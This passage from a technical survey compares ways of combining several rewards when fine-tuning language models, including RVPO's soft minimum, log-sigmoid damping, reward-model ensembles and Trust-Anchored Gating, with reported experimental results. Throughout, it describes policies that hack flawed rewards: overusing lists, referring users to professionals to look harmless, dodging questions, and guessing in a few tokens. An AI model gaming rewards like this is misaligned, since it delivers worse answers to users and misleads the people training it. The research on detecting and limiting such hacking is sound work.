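The difference is roughly a penalty on variance. Write each reward as the response's mean plus a deviation δ_i. The mean factors out of the exponentials, leaving the average of exp(−kδ_i), and for small deviations exp(−kδ_i) ≈ 1 − kδ_i + k²δ_i²/2. The deviations average zero, so the middle term disappears and the average is 1 + k²/2 times the variance. Since log(1 + y) ≈ y for small y,

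soft minimum ≈ mean − (k/2) · variance

The uneven response has a variance of 0.08, so the penalty at k = 5 is 0.20 and the result is again 0.50. The approximation fails for large k. At k = 20 it gives −0.10, while the exact value is 0.35.

Montero and colleagues also tried subtracting the variance directly. Under that rule, raising a reward that is already high increases the variance, which can lower the total. With a penalty coefficient of 1, this happens once a reward is more than 0.5 above the response's mean reward. The soft minimum, by contrast, never falls when a reward rises.

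RVPO (Reward-Variance Policy Optimization) applies the soft minimum to rewards standardized within each group of responses, as in GDPO. A response's lowest score is therefore on the criterion where it does worst relative to its group, which is not necessarily the criterion the policy is worst at.

Suppose that in a group of 16 responses, 14 meet only an easy criterion, one meets both an easy and a hard criterion, and one meets neither:

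| Response | Average of standardized scores (GDPO) | Soft minimum, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both | 2.07 | 0.60 |
| Meets the easy one only | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Meets neither | −2.07 | −3.53 |

Relative to the typical response, GDPO rewards a rare success as strongly as it penalizes a rare failure. RVPO's soft minimum penalizes the failure about five times as strongly as it rewards the success. RVPO should therefore be good at removing occasional failures but slower to teach something the policy can rarely do. A Chebyshev rule applied to average rewards would instead put its weight on the criterion the policy rarely meets.

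### What the RVPO experiments found

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions, each with 5 to 17 criteria. GPT-4o mini judged whether a response met each criterion. They evaluated six checkpoints per run on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical questions. The table gives the score at the best checkpoint and then at the last one, averaged over five runs:

| Training rule | 3B | 7B | 14B |
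|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of criteria (GRPO) | 0.179, 0.064 | 0.213, 0.035 | 0.232, 0.039 |
| One overall grade (GRPO) | 0.167, 0.072 | 0.196, 0.160 | 0.242, 0.143 |
| Average of standardized scores (GDPO) | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.207, 0.042 |
| Hard minimum of standardized scores | 0.180, 0.136 | 0.190, 0.041 | 0.243, 0.157 |
| RVPO, k rising from 0.5 to 2 | 0.180, 0.154 | 0.214, 0.152 | 0.254, 0.217 |

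RVPO's main advantage is that its scores fall less late in training. The 14B GDPO runs ended with a mean of 0.042 and a standard deviation of 0.084, which is consistent with four runs finishing near zero and one at about 0.21. RVPO's final scores varied about half as much, with a standard deviation of 0.044. Either reward hacking or unstable optimization could explain a collapse like GDPO's, and benchmark scores alone are not enough to distinguish them.

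The differences are smaller at the best checkpoint. At 14B, a single overall grade from the judge reached 0.242 and RVPO reached 0.254, a gap that may be noise.

The comparison also favours RVPO in two ways. Montero and colleagues chose its schedule for k from 11 settings using HealthBench results for the 7B model. The chosen schedule finished at 0.204 in that trial but averaged 0.152 over five new runs, so luck played a part in the choice. More importantly, the criteria came with priority weights, such as 1.0 for essential and 0.3 for optional, but these had no effect in GDPO because they were applied before each reward was standardized, which cancels any constant multiplier. When Montero and colleagues applied the weights after standardizing, GDPO's final 7B score rose from 0.026 to 0.213, slightly above RVPO's 0.204. These are single runs, but they suggest that a weighted sum with sensible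 weights may perform just as well.

A second task had only two rewards and required models to call software tools correctly and in the right format. Models trained with RVPO learned the format faster than those trained with GDPO, but final accuracy was the same for the 1.5B model (71.9%) and about the same for the 3B model (80.4% against 80.7%).

### Damping scores that are already high

Wang and colleagues flatten the reward itself, which is another way to remove the gain from inflating it. They use a log-sigmoid transformation, log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score. The transformation's slope is the probability that people would prefer the reference, so it falls from close to 1 for very poor responses to 0.5 at the reference and 0.1 for a response that would beat the reference 90% of the time.

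The transformed score can exceed the reference by at most log 2, or about 0.69, however far the policy inflates the raw score. At β = 1, raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes it ten times as likely without the transformation, but only about 1% more likely with it. The learned reward model is probably not accurate enough to distinguish two such responses reliably, so the tenfold increase would mostly reward noise.

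The slope also never exceeds 1 and does not depend on the other rewards. A reward stuck at a low value therefore keeps its normal influence but cannot dominate training the way it can under the Chebyshev rule.

Wang and colleagues first tested the transformation on one reward at a time. It produced higher win rates at every distance from the starting model, and the policies relied less on two shortcuts: formatting answers as lists to look helpful, and telling users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer to look harmless. These improvements must come from damping high scores, because a single reward has no others to be balanced against. Neither centring on the reference nor applying the log-sigmoid helped on its own.

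They then added the transformed rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared this sum with the best of nine plain weighted sums. A response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum won more often even close to the starting model, where hacking is rare, so balancing the two rewards helped in addition to reducing hacking. Its lead was larger further from the starting model, where the plain sum's quality was already declining.

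Maura-Rivero and colleagues reshaped the harmlessness reward with the Inada transformation, named after conditions on utility functions in economics under which each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last. Above the threshold the transformation is logarithmic, so unlike the log-sigmoid it has no upper limit. The helpfulness reward stayed linear, so the policy could still gain by inflating it.

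Their ablation gives little evidence that the gain came from damping the reward for good responses. The steeper penalty on bad responses seems to have mattered more. Restoring full credit above the threshold slightly reduced harmlessness and slightly improved helpfulness, while removing the double penalty below it sharply reduced helpfulness as the model dodged more questions.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces each response's reward with the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that it beats, which caps the reward at 1. A response that beats 95% of them can gain only 0.05 more. The paper reports that this calibration reduces reward hacking with a single reward. It would also put several rewards on a common scale for a worst-case rule, though a response can beat most of an unsafe model's responses and still be unsafe.

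### Several reward models for the same quality

Taking the minimum has a different purpose when all the reward models estimate the same quality. A bad response then gets a high score only if every model overrates it. If each of five models independently overrates a particular bad response with probability 10%, all five do so with probability 1 in 100,000.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgment, and they flipped 25% of its preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses by the lowest of the five scores, true quality did not fall as the number of responses grew. Picking by the average score eventually lowered it. In PPO training, using the lowest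 score reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty (0.01) to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They also varied the random seed of pretraining, which made the models' errors more diverse and the ensembles better. But the models still shared some errors. Policies trained on the ensembles wrote summaries that were too short when rewarded for factuality and too long when rewarded for summary quality. Assistants overused stock answer formats. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the minimum performed worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation.

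Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that with averaging over n reward models, the trained policy's true reward approaches the best possible at a rate of 1/√n as n grows, provided that the models' errors average out to zero. Adding models does not help if, for example, they all overrate lists.

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble requires the models to share a zero point, even when they all score the same quality. Eisenstein and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) computes the rewards implied by several DPO models, subtracts each model's average reward on held-out responses to the same prompt, and then takes the minimum.

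*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that reward models trained separately on the same preferences disagree substantially, and proposes accounting for that variance when optimizing the policy.

### Pressure on a single reward model

This protection disappears when the scores measure different qualities. A high harmlessness score is no evidence that the helpfulness score is correct, so the harmlessness model does not stop training from exploiting errors in the helpfulness model. Suppose a response scores 0.9 on harmlessness and 0.3 on helpfulness. Inflating the harmlessness score would not raise the minimum, but exploiting an error in the helpfulness model would raise it by as much as the helpfulness score rises, up to 0.9.

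A worst-case rule also magnifies such errors. Suppose five rewards have equal weights and one model overrates a response by 0.5. The average rises by 0.1, which at β = 0.1 makes the response 2.7 times likelier. If the worst-case rule instead puts all the weight on that reward, the combined reward rises by 0.5 and the response becomes 148 times likelier. Errors in the other four models no longer matter, so whether the rule helps or does harm depends on how reliable the lowest-scoring model is. Using an ensemble of reward models for each quality, and combining their scores before the worst-case rule compares the qualities, would reduce this risk.

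Direct measurements of reward hacking under Chebyshev, max-min or soft-minimum training are scarce. Montero and colleagues simulated faulty judging by randomly flipping half the verdicts on one weak criterion, which made those verdicts uninformative. The hard minimum then gave that criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, compared with 1.2 times under RVPO. Before the flips, the hard minimum had given it slightly less than an equal share, even though it was the weakest criterion. That smaller share fits the earlier example, in which standardizing within a group shifted emphasis away from the hard criterion.

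HealthBench scores changed by no more than 0.008 in these tests. But the tests used random errors, which are hard to exploit because they don't consistently raise the score of any type of response. Montero and colleagues did not try a judge that consistently overrated long answers, which would be a more serious test.

The clearest measurement comes from Li and colleagues, who trained models on the hard minimum of two rewards. One reward was 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem, and the other was 1 for a response under 200 tokens. They compared it with their own rule, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), which gives 1 for a correct short answer, 0.5 for a correct long one and 0 for any wrong answer. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

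| Training reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Average tokens | Responses both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Minimum | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| TAG | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

Training on the minimum reward failed as badly as training on the sum, and the policy learned to guess in about nine tokens. The TAG policy has a higher average minimum reward (last column) than the policy trained to maximize it, so guessing is not the best policy under the minimum. TAG differs from the minimum only in giving half credit for correct long answers. Without that credit, the policy was not rewarded for learning to solve problems before learning to shorten the solutions, so it ended up guessing.

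TAG requires identifying the reward that matters most. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that moves the policy least from its starting point. In all their tests, that reward was correctness. TAG does not carry over to cases where either of two goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, could reasonably take priority.

They also tested a reward for negative answers, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative correct answer. On the rest, no response can earn both rewards, so the minimum is always zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Qwen3-4B ended up giving negative answers 76% of the time and solved 5.1% of problems. Qwen3-1.7B did not collapse, but it solved 38.7%, compared with 48.1% when trained on correctness alone. Training on the plain sum of the rewards was worse for both models, with almost every answer negative.

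A soft minimum may not avoid these failures. At k = 5, it still gives 0.14 to a response that earns one reward and misses the other. Li and colleagues' theorem therefore applies when the soft minimum combines the raw rewards before GRPO normalizes them, and training should eventually favour the easy reward. The theorem does not cover RVPO, which standardizes the rewards individually before combining them.

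Chebyshev scalarization of average rewards would probably limit the damage from the flawed reward. On Qwen3-1.7B, a policy trained on correctness alone is right 31% of the time and gives a negative answer 4% of the time, while a fully hacked policy is right about 2% of the time and always gives a negative answer. The hacked policy scores higher on an equally weighted sum of the two rewards, by 1.02 to 0.35. The max-min objective is highest for a mixture that uses the correctness-only policy for about 78% of responses and the hacked policy for the rest, which averages about 0.25 on both rewards. Correctness would then fall to about 25% instead of 2%, but the policy would still lose some correct answers in order to raise a reward that has no value.
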